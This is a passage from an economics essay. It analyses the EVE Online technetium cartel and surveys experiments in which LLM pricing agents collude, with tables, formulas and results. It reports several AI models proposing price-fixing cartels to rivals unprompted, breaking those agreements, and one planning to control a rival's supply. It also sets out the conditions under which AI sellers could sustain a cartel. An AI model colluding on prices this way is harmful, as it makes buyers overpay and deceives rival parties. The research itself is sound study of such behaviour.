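*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*)

Suppose members share a monthly profit of 100 equally, a member who cheats can take all of it for one month, and nobody earns anything afterwards. With two members, *C* is 50 and *δ* must be at least 0.5. With five, *C* is 20 and *δ* must be at least 0.8. Larger cartels are harder to sustain because each member's share is smaller, so each has more to gain by cheating.

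OTEC had five members, but this example makes its agreement look harder to sustain than it was. No signatory could take over the market by cheating, because each moon produced only 100 units an hour. A cheat could increase its sales only by the amount it had promised to withhold. Suppose each member can mine 100 units and the price without an agreement is 100. If every member withholds 10 units and the price rises to 150, then *C* is 13,500, *D* is about 15,000 and *N* is 10,000, ignoring costs. In this case, the agreement holds if *δ* is at least 0.3.

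That example assumes that a 10 percent cut in supply raises the price by half, which requires demand to respond very little to price. In the forum thread *Tech alchemy potential is 5x that of max possible production of all tech moons?* (Hrothgar Nilsson, 2012), the player Pipa Porto argued that this was the case, because the volume traded had barely changed as the price rose, and concluded that the cartel had no need to cut supply at all. But sellers can't choose both the price and the quantity sold. If they sold as much as before at a much higher price, demand must have grown. They may instead have made a cut too small for players to notice.

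Seizing another member's moon was a bigger temptation than overselling, because a captured moon produced income every month. The joint fleet made seizure expensive, and the expectation that CCP would make technetium less valuable also discouraged it. In *Fixing Technetium* (2012), corestwo, one of GoonSwarm's economists, gave that expectation as one of two reasons a technetium cartel was possible. The other was that the moons were highly regional. If a moon will be worth 7.2 billion ISK a month for only six more months, an invader can win at most about 43 billion from it, and a war against several alliances may cost more than that. An expected end normally makes a cartel less stable by lowering *δ*, but in this case it probably discouraged invasion more than it encouraged overselling, which brought in little.

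### A substitute recipe

CCP responded by letting players make the same product without technetium. It did not forbid the agreement or punish anyone for it. In *Tech is fine l2p*, published in July 2012, game designer CCP Fozzie wrote that technetium's price and its concentration in one part of the game had transferred wealth out of proportion to the effort and risk.

Manufacturers use technetium in the form of platinum technite, which they make by combining it with platinum, a cheaper moon mineral. EVE Ref's *Platinum Technite Reaction Formula* lists the ordinary recipe as 100 technetium and 100 platinum for 200 platinum technite, and players' calculations in 2012 used the same quantities. CCP's new recipe turned 100 cobalt and 100 platinum into 20 platinum technite and returned 90 of the platinum. Cobalt, a common moon mineral, had recently sold for about 500 ISK.

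One unit of platinum technite therefore took half a unit of technetium or five units of cobalt, plus half a unit of platinum either way. Each reaction ran for an hour, so the new recipe spread the hourly running cost over 20 units instead of 200. If *T* is the price of technetium, *c* the price of cobalt and *F* the hourly running cost, the two methods cost the same when

*T*/2 + *F*/200 = 5*c* + *F*/20

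*T* = 10*c* + 0.09*F*

Above that price, manufacturers save money by switching to cobalt, so it acts as a ceiling on the price of technetium. In the thread *Implications for the proposed Technetium changes* (IHaveCandyGetInTheVan69, 2012), the market analyst Akita T estimated that fuel cost about 350,000 ISK an hour for each reaction. With cobalt at 500 ISK, the ceiling is 36,500 ISK, made up of 5,000 for cobalt and 31,500 for processing. Akita T assumed that nobody would run a reaction for less than 100 million ISK of profit a month, which raises the ceiling to about 50,000 ISK.

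CCP originally planned to give 10 units of platinum technite instead of 20, so that 20 cobalt would replace one technetium. Akita T's method put the ceiling under that plan at about 105,000. On 24 July, after watching the market and reading players' estimates, CCP Fozzie announced in the same thread that the output would be doubled.

These ceilings depended on cobalt staying cheap, and speculators had already pushed its price above 3,000 ISK, so Akita T expected technetium to settle between 75,000 and 85,000 ISK. The supply of cobalt was less of a problem. One player guessed that there were about 4,000 cobalt moons, which could replace the output of 400 technetium moons at a ratio of ten to one.

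The announcement lowered the price of technetium before anyone could use the recipe. CCP Fozzie had cited a technetium price of 180,000 ISK, and by 27 July it was selling for 94,297 ISK. Pipa Porto pointed out that nobody had yet made any platinum technite from cobalt. Anyone with a stockpile had reason to sell before the ceiling took effect.

Another player objected that the cartel could price its technetium just below the cost of the cobalt substitute, taking less profit but leaving cobalt producers with none. That works if the substitute costs more than technetium would without a cartel. But technetium had already cost about 101,000 ISK in December 2011, months before OTEC, and the substitute capped its price at 50,000 to 90,000 ISK. Once the price reached that cap, withholding technetium could not raise it further, because cobalt would fill the gap at the same price.

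CCP had used this remedy in 2008, when it introduced substitute recipes for four other moon minerals, including neodymium. The rival neodymium scheme therefore faced a substitute from the start. Players had been warning CCP about technetium since November 2009.

### How the cartel broke down

In April 2013, CCP Fozzie announced in *Resource Shakeup in Odyssey* that the next step, in an expansion due on 4 June, would be to shift much of the value of moon mining from technetium to the four rarest minerals. According to the companion post, *Resource Rebalancing in Odyssey*, microprocessors, a component of Tech 2 equipment, would need two nanotransistors, which contain platinum technite, instead of five. CCP would also add the rarest minerals to 227 existing moons chosen at random by a program.

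In August, players in *Technetium and Nanotransistors* (george harries, 2013) discussed why prices had since collapsed. The most detailed answer attributed the collapse partly to the end of the cartel but more to the new recipes, which had reduced demand while supply stayed the same.

Many of the newly valuable moons were in Fountain, a region that belonged to TEST. Imperium News, which gives GoonSwarm's side of the story, says that GoonSwarm first tried to buy moons from TEST, whose leaders agreed and then accepted a better offer. On 6 June 2013 GoonSwarm's leader, The Mittani, announced an invasion of Fountain. "Odyssey has come--and it has left us destitute," he said, in a speech quoted in GamesRadar+'s *EVE Online's Fountain War*. He added that it did not matter who was right, because someone else would take the region if GoonSwarm did not. CCP's *Battle for 6VDT-H* also says that both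 sides wanted the moons. The deciding battle involved 4,070 players, and TEST withdrew from the region.

Pandemic Legion and Northern Coalition both fought for TEST, so four of the five signatories were now at war. Relations between GoonSwarm and TEST were already getting worse before the expansion, and TEST had helped destroy one of the coalition's fleets. CCP's changes still best explain the timing. While technetium was the most valuable mineral, both alliances had more to lose by fighting each other. Once the most valuable moons were outside the agreement, keeping it no longer protected much income.

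The pact not to attack technetium moons continued after the price of technetium fell. Northern Coalition broke it by going to war over Venal, a northern region, but the other members still treated it as in effect. In January 2014 Pandemic Legion threatened to leave the pact if GoonSwarm's coalition sent its largest ships into another war.

Later that year the two sides renewed the pact. *OTEC and the B0TLRD Accords* bans attacks on mining stations and other structures, the theft of minerals from moons and the harassment of tenants in either side's territory. It does not mention technetium prices or sales. A flagrant, intentional breach voids both treaties, but under a clause headed "Fuckups happen", the actions of rogue members do not necessarily void them, provided the two sides keep talking.

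That clause solves the problem of accidental attacks, which the simple condition for a cartel leaves out. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each month that some pilot attacks the wrong station by mistake. If one such attack ends the agreement, the chance that it lasts two years is 0.95^24, or about 29 percent, even if neither leader ever wants to cheat. With thousands of pilots on each side, the leaders needed a way to overlook accidents without encouraging deliberate attacks.

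### Diplomacy or a flaw in the game?

In the thread *New dev blog* (2012), Grath Telkin, a leader of Pandemic Legion, credited OTEC's success to organisation. He said that no other group could fill three fleets at short notice, and that critics really wanted CCP to weaken "the organizational skills of the OTEC group". In *War spikes in the Eve Online universe* (2014), the economist Yanis Varoufakis argued that the whole point of the game is to corner markets and form cartels, and that ordinary models of supply and demand therefore do not apply.

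Technetium's price history suggests otherwise. In *The 10 resons why Technetium needs a nerf* (2011), a player put the price at about 101,000 ISK in December 2011 and already blamed a cartel. Akita T replied that there was no cartel, because most owners were rushing to sell, often to traders who then resold at a higher price. Akita T argued that a real cartel would have pushed the price above 250,000 ISK. The price never seems to have reached that level under OTEC. *What is going on with mineral prices* (2012), by Guðmundsson writing as CCP Dr.EyjoG, listed moon materials among the causes of inflation in 2010 and 2011.

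Two other minerals, dysprosium and promethium, are an even better comparison. They were spread more widely across the game, which corestwo thought made them far harder to cartelise. Yet corestwo noted in the thread on the proposed changes that both had once passed 180,000 ISK, because each in turn was the scarcest ingredient in Tech 2 production. Technetium peaked at about the same price under OTEC, so scarcity could evidently produce such prices without a cartel.

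OTEC therefore accounts for at most the rise from 101,000 to 180,000, and part of that rise probably had other causes. Guðmundsson reported that output per player had jumped 28 percent in December 2011 and kept growing, and busier players buy more ships.

Diplomacy probably mattered more for who kept the money. Before the agreement, small fleets could regularly stop the mining. Afterwards, a raider risked meeting several alliances at once. Grath Telkin insisted there were still daily fights over technetium moons. Another player replied that there had been no serious war over them since OTEC began, apart from one brief attempt by the alliance the joint fleet had faced. Both could be right if small raids continued but large invasions stopped.

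CCP made technetium scarce, and skilled diplomats made that scarcity safer and somewhat more profitable to exploit. When CCP changed the recipes in 2013, the same people were just as well organised, but their agreement no longer kept technetium expensive.

### When AI agents should sustain a cartel

AI agents could meet the condition on *δ* more easily than the alliances did, because they can check each other's prices constantly. In the example where a cheat takes the whole market, a cartel of *n* members needs a *δ* of at least 1 − 1/*n*. Suppose a cartel has a 95 percent chance of surviving each month, and its members do not otherwise discount the future. If they take a month to notice cheating, the cartel can have at most 20 members. If they notice within a day, it can have up to nearly 600, so impatience will rarely stop AI agents from colluding where prices are public.

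Outsiders are a more likely obstacle. A high price attracts new sellers, who can arrive within minutes in a market with free accounts and cheap computing. OTEC was safe from this because nobody could create another technetium moon. AI agents have similar protection only when they sell something newcomers can't quickly supply, such as computing capacity during a shortage, exclusive data, or a raw material like the copper that agents monopolised in SpaceMolt, a game world for AI agents.

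Buyers must also lack a good alternative. If they can switch to a substitute that costs 10 percent more, the cartel can raise the price by about 10 percent at most, however well its members cooperate.

To sustain a cartel, agents must expect to keep dealing with each other under names they can't easily replace. An agent that knows its task ends on Friday loses nothing by cheating that day, and if the others foresee this, they have less reason to cooperate on Thursday. OTEC's members knew that CCP would eventually act, but not when. A cartel may survive even when owners frequently replace their agents, if each new agent inherits the old one's records and instructions.

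Members must also be able to see cheating, and their response has to hurt the cheater more than it hurts everyone else. Public prices make undercutting easy to spot, but they don't show secret discounts or private deals. Agents that punish every apparent breach will also end agreements by mistake, as one pilot's error could have done in EVE. The longest-lasting cartels should therefore be those whose members can ask for an explanation before punishing.

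If all these conditions hold, a few AI sellers told to maximise profit should be able to keep prices above the competitive level, meaning the prices that result when each seller does the best it can for itself given what the others do. Experiments can test whether they do this without being told to collude. If new sellers can enter freely or buyers have a close substitute, high prices should not last, even if the agents openly agree on them.

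The technetium case also suggests how two remedies would compare. A marketplace could stop its sellers from messaging each other, or it could open a second source of supply at a known cost. If the sellers hold a genuinely scarce good, the message ban should lower prices only a little, because scarcity would keep them high even without collusion. The second source should lower prices further, and they should start falling when the marketplace announces it, at least if sellers hold stock they can sell before the new supply arrives.

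## Price collusion among AI agents

The technetium cartel was an explicit agreement between alliances, but sellers can also keep prices high without discussing them. Suppose two sellers each charge $1.80 for similar products that would sell for $1.47 if the sellers competed. Economists call this tacit collusion if neither seller undercuts the other because each expects retaliation. The sellers might instead charge $1.80 out of habit or because they misjudge demand, in which case either could cut its price without the other reacting.

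Buyers overpay in every case, but the remedies differ. Blocking messages between sellers could prevent an explicit agreement but not tacit collusion. Unenforced high prices may end by themselves once a seller discovers that undercutting is profitable. Most experiments with AI agents have measured only prices and profits, which can show that buyers overpay but not why.

### Sellers that see only prices

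*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents could not message each other, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the rival was also an AI. Their main instruction was to maximise profit in the long run.

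When the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first one sells

100 × e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

units, each of which costs $1 to make. The cheaper firm sells more, but the other keeps some customers. The competitive price is about $1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92. Each firm earns about $22 a round at the competitive price and $34 at the monopoly price. If one firm stays at the monopoly price, the other can earn about $41 by cutting to $1.66. With these figures, the condition for a stable cartel requires a *δ* of only about 0.4, so even fairly impatient firms could gain by colluding.

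Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. In the first, they told agents to avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the second, they reminded agents that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Neither prompt mentioned collusion. With the second prompt, prices in the last 50 rounds averaged $1.69, about 15 percent above the competitive level. With the first, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the maximum possible. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt in February 2026, prices averaged $1.79.

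To find out why, they looked at the agents' notes, some of which warned against starting a price war. They then went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's plans with such a warning. Its next price rose by about 4 cents on average, so the notes did affect what the agents charged. However, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Agents also tended to charge less after their rival had charged less, which the researchers considered consistent with punishment. But a seller that only wanted to avoid losing customers would do the same.

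### Sellers that can write to each other

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested what happens when sellers can talk to each other. Five sellers and five buyers, all GPT-4.1 agents, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. The sellers could message each other in ten of the twenty sessions. The prompt did not suggest using the messages to collude.

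Sellers who could communicate asked for higher and more similar prices. Their trades averaged $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages, but they made less total profit, about $451 compared with $613, though the uncertainty ranges for profit overlap. Dividing profit by the average margin gives an estimate of roughly 43 trades per session instead of 79, so the sellers probably lost many sales by asking too much.

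Agrawal and colleagues treated $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between $80 and $100. But with equal numbers of identical buyers and sellers, any price in that range lets everybody trade, so competition alone does not favour $90. The difference between sessions with and without messages is therefore better evidence of collusion than the gap between $90.52 and $90.

Pressure from management had a larger effect on prices than the sellers' messages did. When the chief executive threatened in a note to decommission sellers with poor margins, trades averaged $96.26. An overseer who read the sellers' messages and could restrict them brought the average down to $86.24. With both the threat and the overseer, the average was $96.16, so the sellers apparently gave more weight to the threat.

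Sellers can also collude by dividing up products or customers, so that each has a small monopoly. Lin, Ojha and colleagues studied this in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, where agents competed in several goods at once. Such a division is easy to police, because any sale of a rival's product is a breach. But sellers also specialise when each can make a different product more cheaply, so specialisation alone doesn't prove collusion. To test for collusion, a researcher would have to make one agent start selling its rival's product and see whether the rival retaliates.

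Andon Labs, the firm that ran the office shop with Anthropic, has reported the clearest attempts at explicit price agreements. In its solo test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with each other.

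In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models. The tendency returned with Claude Fable 5, which was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Fable 5 also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In one case, it planned to become a rival's wholesale supplier so it could dictate the rival's prices.

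GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in the Arena round of 24 July 2026. TechFeed reports that they knew their rivals were AIs but saw them only under human pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Sol gave up one cent of its 65-cent margin for a chance to win its rivals' customers. Opus 5 later broke 11 agreements, far more than the other two (*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, 2026).

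Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Some news reports, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), put Opus 5 first with $11,182. TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's average in the solo test, so it isn't evidence that breaking agreements was profitable.

### Forcing one seller to cheat

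Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found a way to test whether anything keeps prices high. They copy a running simulated market, including every agent's history and notes and the random numbers that will affect later choices. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for one round. They then let both markets continue and compare how the other agent behaves in each.

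For example, suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the researchers force one down to $1.63 in the copy. They measure the rival's response in the next round as

(rival's price in the original − rival's price in the copy) / size of the cut

A rival that also drops to $1.63 scores 1, and one that stays at $1.81 scores 0. A seller that maximizes only its current profit scores between 0.29 and 0.44 in this market, because it lowers its price somewhat to keep its customers. Tran and Yu therefore call a cartel enforced only if the rival responds more strongly than such a seller would and the forced price cut is not profitable.

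When Tran and Yu ran two copies without forcing a cut, the models they hosted themselves gave the same answers in 94 to 98 percent of calls, but OpenAI's models did so in only 23 to 45 percent. The mismatches make the results for OpenAI's models less precise but do not bias them.

They also checked that the test could detect punishment. Qwen3-8B agents instructed to punish a price cut scored 1.72, and the rival lost money by cutting its price. In another check, they told agents to care only about the current round, which rules out giving up profit now to deter cheating later. One such agent, running on gpt-oss-20b, still tended to follow its rival's previous price. Fish and colleagues had considered this pattern consistent with punishment, so it cannot establish collusion by itself.

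### Equal profits with and without enforcement

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small models in the market from Fish and colleagues' experiment. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat the profitable ones. Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged far more than the monopoly price and did not respond to its rival. What it learned depended on which rival it trained against.

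When the agent trained against copies of itself, it settled on charging cost plus 50 cents, close to the competitive markup of 47 cents. It ignored a forced price cut. It also kept the 50-cent markup when the researchers multiplied all costs and prices by ten, although the competitive markup was then about $4.70. Its partner never undercut it in any regular way, so during training it earned just as much from a fixed markup as it would have from connecting its own price with its partner's.

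Other agents trained against a scripted rival that copied their last price, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. The rival punished any price cut by matching it in the next round, so the agents learned to keep prices high. When two copies of a trained agent then competed, both charged $2.00, exactly twice the cost, and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. But when the researchers forced either copy to cut its price by 10 percent, the other did not react, so the cut was profitable. The agents had not learned to punish price cuts because the scripted rival never cut first.

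A third group trained against a cheater, which undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent in about half the rounds. These agents learned to match its cuts. In the clearest case, two copies of the same agent also charged $2.00 and earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, almost the same as the pair trained on tit-for-tat. But when either copy was forced to cut its price by 10 percent, the other matched the full cut, and the copy that was forced to cut lost money. Prices and profits alone would not distinguish this pair from one in which either seller could profitably undercut the other.

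Copies enforced high prices in only four of the nine training runs against the cheater, and two of those four were borderline. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Even the pair that enforced its prices didn't deter small cuts, because its $2.00 price is above the monopoly price of $1.92. If one seller drops to $1.90 and the other matches it, both earn slightly more than at $2.00.

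A harsher punishment would have worked better. The cheater stopped cheating for ten rounds if the agent charged at least 10 cents less than both the competitive price and the cheater's own price. Such a price war would have been profitable, but in each run the agents tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses, too rarely for training to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war, the model learned to use it in all four runs, but in three of them it did so mainly in situations like those where they had inserted it. Q-learning, an older algorithm that tries every price, found the price war unaided in 49 of 50 runs, but it needed 30 times as much experience.

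### Why few untrained models punished

Most companies will probably prompt a ready-made model to set prices instead of training one. Of the nine such agents that Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut almost exactly, with a score of 1.01, but it reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 sessions. Its average profit was 14 percent above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance.

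Fish and colleagues found consistently high prices with the same model and prompt, but their runs lasted 300 rounds. Tran and Yu stopped GPT-5.2's sessions after 100 rounds, when average prices were still above the monopoly level and prices in two sessions were falling. The agents may have needed more time to find the most profitable price.

The other models often followed pricing rules that depended little on the market. When all amounts were made ten times larger and nothing else changed, Qwen3-8B went from charging well above the monopoly price to charging just below it. An agent that chooses a price because the number looks reasonable does not need to watch its rival. Qwen3-8B could still punish a rival when told to.

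Agents that wrote about retaliation did not necessarily retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses and some open models did so in up to 16 percent, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. A regulator who relied on the agents' written reasoning would suspect several of them of enforcing a cartel when only GPT-5.2 did.

Tran and Yu found even less punishment in a second market, where traders knew an asset's value and could profit jointly by placing smaller orders, because large orders moved the price against them. No trader punished another unless instructed to. When Qwen3-8B traders could send one message a round, about four fifths of their messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded to a forced breach. These traders also placed orders of much the same size however active the market was, so by the usual measure of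 outcomes they appeared very competitive in a quiet market and collusive in a busy one.

The test forces a price cut for only one round, so an agent that ignores a brief cut but punishes a lasting one would seem harmless. Tran and Yu also tested few of the most capable models, and none that could negotiate at length as the Arena agents did.

### How easily high prices break down

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in the same market, using a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Two agents told to value future profits settled at $1.80. Two told to maximise only current profit settled at $1.47, the competitive price. A mixed pair settled at $1.62. When both agents valued future profits but only one could see the other's past prices, the average price was $1.58.

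They had predicted this last result from a version of the condition for a stable cartel. If a seller notices a rival's cheating with probability *ρ* each round, the rival will cooperate when

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *C* + *ρ*(*C* − *N*))

where *C*, *D* and *N* are the profits from cooperating, cheating and competing. A lower *ρ* does raise the threshold, but not by much here. With the profits calculated earlier and the agents' *δ* of 0.95, a seller would need to notice only about one breach in thirty. It could do that without seeing any prices, because its own sales would fall by about 40 percent if the other firm undercut a monopoly price to $1.66. Careful sellers could therefore have kept colluding, and the fact that these agents did not suggests that their high prices depended on copying visible prices more than on any calculation of threats.

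Pairing the DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning program also kept prices from settling, and they ended only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. Pairing it with a smaller DeepSeek model made hardly any difference. The smaller model took longer to settle but ended up following the larger model's price.

Keppo and colleagues reported that adding sellers eventually broke up collusion. Prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. They used $1.47 as the competitive price throughout, but that is the competitive price for two sellers, and their demand formula gives a lower one with each seller added.

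| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price for that number | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Prices fell as the number of sellers rose above three, but with five sellers they were still far above the competitive level. With three, the price was exactly what a monopolist would charge. That price was also a round number and twice the cost, like the price Tran and Yu's trained agents chose, so the sellers may have chosen it out of habit.

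Prompts had a larger effect than any of these changes. Two GPT-5-mini agents that valued future profits charged $2.31. This was so far above the monopoly price that each earned only about $24 a round, little more than the $22 they would have earned by competing. When Keppo and colleagues told the agents to avoid collusion, the price fell to $1.04, barely above cost. One sentence in the prompt can apparently prevent high prices, but sellers who profit from them have no reason to include it.

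Prices also depend on what the agents can see. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Two agents that saw the full price history and set a new price each round kept prices so high that buyers received only 15 percent of the gains from trade. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, left buyers with 95 percent. In a gentler market, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each cut the price increase roughly in half.

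More sellers did not reliably keep prices down there either. In one run, four agents all charged the maximum allowed price from round 74 on. In another, three agents repeatedly undercut each other and then raised prices again. These were single runs, so they show what can happen but not how often.

One of the mixed pairs kept prices high without any enforcement. One agent charged the maximum price in each of the last 100 rounds and never retaliated, although the other undercut it slightly in a third of them. The second agent took 66 percent of the profit, a split a human manager would probably have objected to. Together, the two agents earned 98 percent of what a monopolist would.

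Prices can also exceed the competitive level without collusion. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), AI agents repeated a 1962 trading experiment first run with humans. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own price limit, and the competitive price was $2.00. By the fifth round the human traders had averaged $2.03. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents averaged $2.24, GPT-5.4-mini agents $2.13, and GPT-5.4 agents $1.82. A sellers' cartel cannot explain the whole pattern, because the GPT-5.4 agents traded below the competitive price on average.

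The agents in that experiment also improved their offers mostly by one cent at a time, although they could not send messages. Agrawal and colleagues had treated repeated one-cent reductions as a possible signal between colluding sellers. Struski and colleagues recommend caution in interpreting such signals until researchers know how AI traders behave when they are not colluding.

These experiments produced different results partly because they set up competition differently. Long-run goals, few sellers and full price histories make high prices more likely. In the *Agent Bazaar* market where firms undercut each other into bankruptcy, there were five sellers, and customers bought from the cheapest firm they compared. But none of these features determines the outcome by itself, as the four agents that charged the maximum price show.

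### Compared with the technetium cartel

AI agents have shown they can start a cartel. Models from two companies have proposed minimum prices to their rivals without being told to, and other models have accepted. AI agents have also kept prices high without communicating. That would have been difficult for the alliances in EVE Online, which could not easily see how much technetium the others were holding back.

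AI agents have been much worse than players at keeping price agreements. OTEC's signatories avoided a major war over technetium for about a year, while Sol broke the agreement it had proposed as soon as the others accepted it. The difference may be how much a seller gains by breaking the agreement. An OTEC alliance that did so could sell only what its moons produced, but a vending machine that is one cent cheaper may take many of its rivals' customers. If so, AI sellers with limited stock or computing capacity should keep price agreements longer than sellers that can serve the whole market.

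In these experiments, AI sellers have punished each other only mildly. GPT-5.2 and some of the trained models matched price cuts, but no language model came up with costly price wars as a punishment and used them regularly without help. OTEC's members sent hundreds of pilots to defend one another's mines, but none of the experiments has shown several AI sellers sharing the cost of punishing a cheater or driving off an outsider.

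Agents have also not shown that they can forgive a mistake. If two agents copy each other's last price, a single mistaken cut can pass back and forth between them for many rounds. The alliances' later treaty, by contrast, let leaders talk before treating an accident as a breach. The Arena agents could have done the same by email.

The largest gap in these experiments is that they fixed the number of sellers in advance, which protected AI sellers from new competitors much as the limited number of moons protected OTEC. Fable 5 came closest of any agent to securing a scarce resource for itself, with its plan to control a rival's supply. A version of the Arena in which a new machine can open whenever prices rise would show whether agents can keep prices high despite new competition.

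## Manipulated prices and currencies

A cartel such as OTEC profits by raising the price its customers pay. Traders can also profit by raising a reference price, even if no customer pays it. A reference price is one that a system computes from past trades and uses to decide how much to pay traders. Lenders use reference prices to value collateral, betting markets use them to settle bets on Bitcoin, and in 2012 CCP used them to set rewards for EVE players who destroyed enemy ships. Anyone who can move a reference price has a reason to do so if it costs less than the extra payment it brings.

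### Loyalty points for destroyed ships

In factional warfare, EVE players join the militias of computer-controlled empires and fight over territory. The Inferno expansion, released in May 2012, began awarding them loyalty points for killing enemy players. They could spend the points, together with some ISK, on goods in their empire's store and sell the goods to other players. CCP based the number of points on the value of the ship and cargo destroyed, using an average of recent market prices for each item.

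Players earned one point for every 10,000 ISK of property they destroyed, according to *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox* (Aryth, 2012), a forum post by the GoonSwarm member who later recruited The Judge. CCP had assumed that a point was worth about 1,000 ISK. At that price, players who destroyed their own property would get back only a tenth of its value.

Let *P* be an item's reference price, *k* the points paid per ISK of *P*, *v* the value of a point in ISK, and *c* what the item really cost. A player who destroys one of their own items gains

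*v* × *k* × *P* − *c*

With CCP's figures, *v* × *k* is one tenth, so the trick is profitable only if the reference price is more than ten times the true cost.

Aryth and four others enlisted alts in opposing militias, filled haulers with cargo and had one alt destroy another's ship. At first, a bug paid points for the whole cargo, including goods that survived the explosion, so they did not need to manipulate prices. They could collect the surviving goods and destroy them again. If half the cargo survived each time, repeating this would earn points for twice the cargo's original value.

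They began with datacores, a research item with a reference price of 317,000 ISK. Each one earned about 63 points, worth some 127,000 ISK at the 2,000 ISK a point that Aryth reports. A datacore cost 25 points and 25,000 ISK in the store, or about 75,000 ISK in total, so the group gained roughly 52,000 ISK on each. The store price was this low because the group had donated points to its own empire, and prices fell as the empire's position in the war improved. After CCP fixed the bug, each datacore earned half as many points and lost the group about 12,000 ISK.

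The group then set out to raise *P*. Its members guessed that CCP averaged prices across the whole game over three months. To check, they chose an implant that players traded only five to ten times in 90 days and sold it among themselves at inflated prices. The implant's reference price hit a record at CCP's next update. They did the same with an unwanted item from the loyalty store.

The manipulators wanted an item that hardly anybody traded because a single sale could then greatly change its average price. To use invented round numbers, suppose players have sold an item nine times in three months for 1 million ISK each, and a manipulator buys one for 991 million from an alt, another of their own characters. The average rises to 100 million, and the manipulator loses only the market fees. If a point is worth 1,000 ISK, every further item costs 1 million to buy and earns points worth 10 million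 when destroyed. With 9,999 honest sales instead of nine, the same purchase would raise the average only to about 1.1 million, and the manipulator would lose about 890,000 ISK on each item destroyed.

Aryth says the group ended up paying 81 ISK a point. At one point per 10,000 ISK, that implies a reference price about 120 times the true cost, far beyond CCP's tenfold margin. The group sold so many goods from the store that the prices of implants and some datacores collapsed, which hurt traders who had nothing to do with the war. It also spent points upgrading captured territory, and other members of the militia took the credit.

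Engadget put the profit at over 5 trillion ISK, enough to buy about 10,000 one-month game-time codes, worth $175,000. O'Connor (2012), in *EVE Online Goons manipulate war for staggering profit*, valued a trillion ISK at about $30,000, which would make the profit about $150,000. Sean Conover, a security administrator at CCP, said in Prima Games' *CCP* that the company had not verified the 5 trillion figure, but that the players had collected points "in the low single-digit billions". Three billion points at 1,000 to 2,000 ISK each would be worth 3 to 6 trillion ISK, so the claim is plausible at pre-collapse prices, although the group could not have sold everything at those prices.

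### Cheating or clever trading?

CCP had always let players manipulate markets, and Aryth presented the scheme as another example of this. Game Informer's *Eve Players Loot New In-Game System For Unheard-of Wealth, Troll Everyone* (2012) also called it "creative use of game mechanics" rather than "exploits". But Aryth weakened that defence by writing in a post that the group designed a "theoretical exploit" after reading about the new system.

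CCP intervened on 21 June, the day of Aryth's post. In *Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points*, CCP Navigator (2012) announced that staff had adjusted some average prices and opened an investigation. In *The FW Exploit 2012*, CCP Games (2012) ruled the scheme an exploit because players could in effect print loyalty points, even though they had to put in some ISK. Conover likewise compared it to printing a currency rather than stealing one.

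That reason is too broad by itself, since every legitimate kill in factional warfare also creates points. A better distinction is whether anyone could refuse the price. When a speculator corners the market in a mineral, buyers can wait or use something else. CCP's software automatically paid out based on the inflated average price, which no player had agreed to.

CCP Games confiscated the points and the goods bought with them, and returned the ISK the five players had spent. It left their accounts in good standing because they had reported the flaw themselves, and promised the usual reward to the player who sent the report. But they had used the scheme for about two weeks before reporting it, and CCP said they should have reported it before using it.

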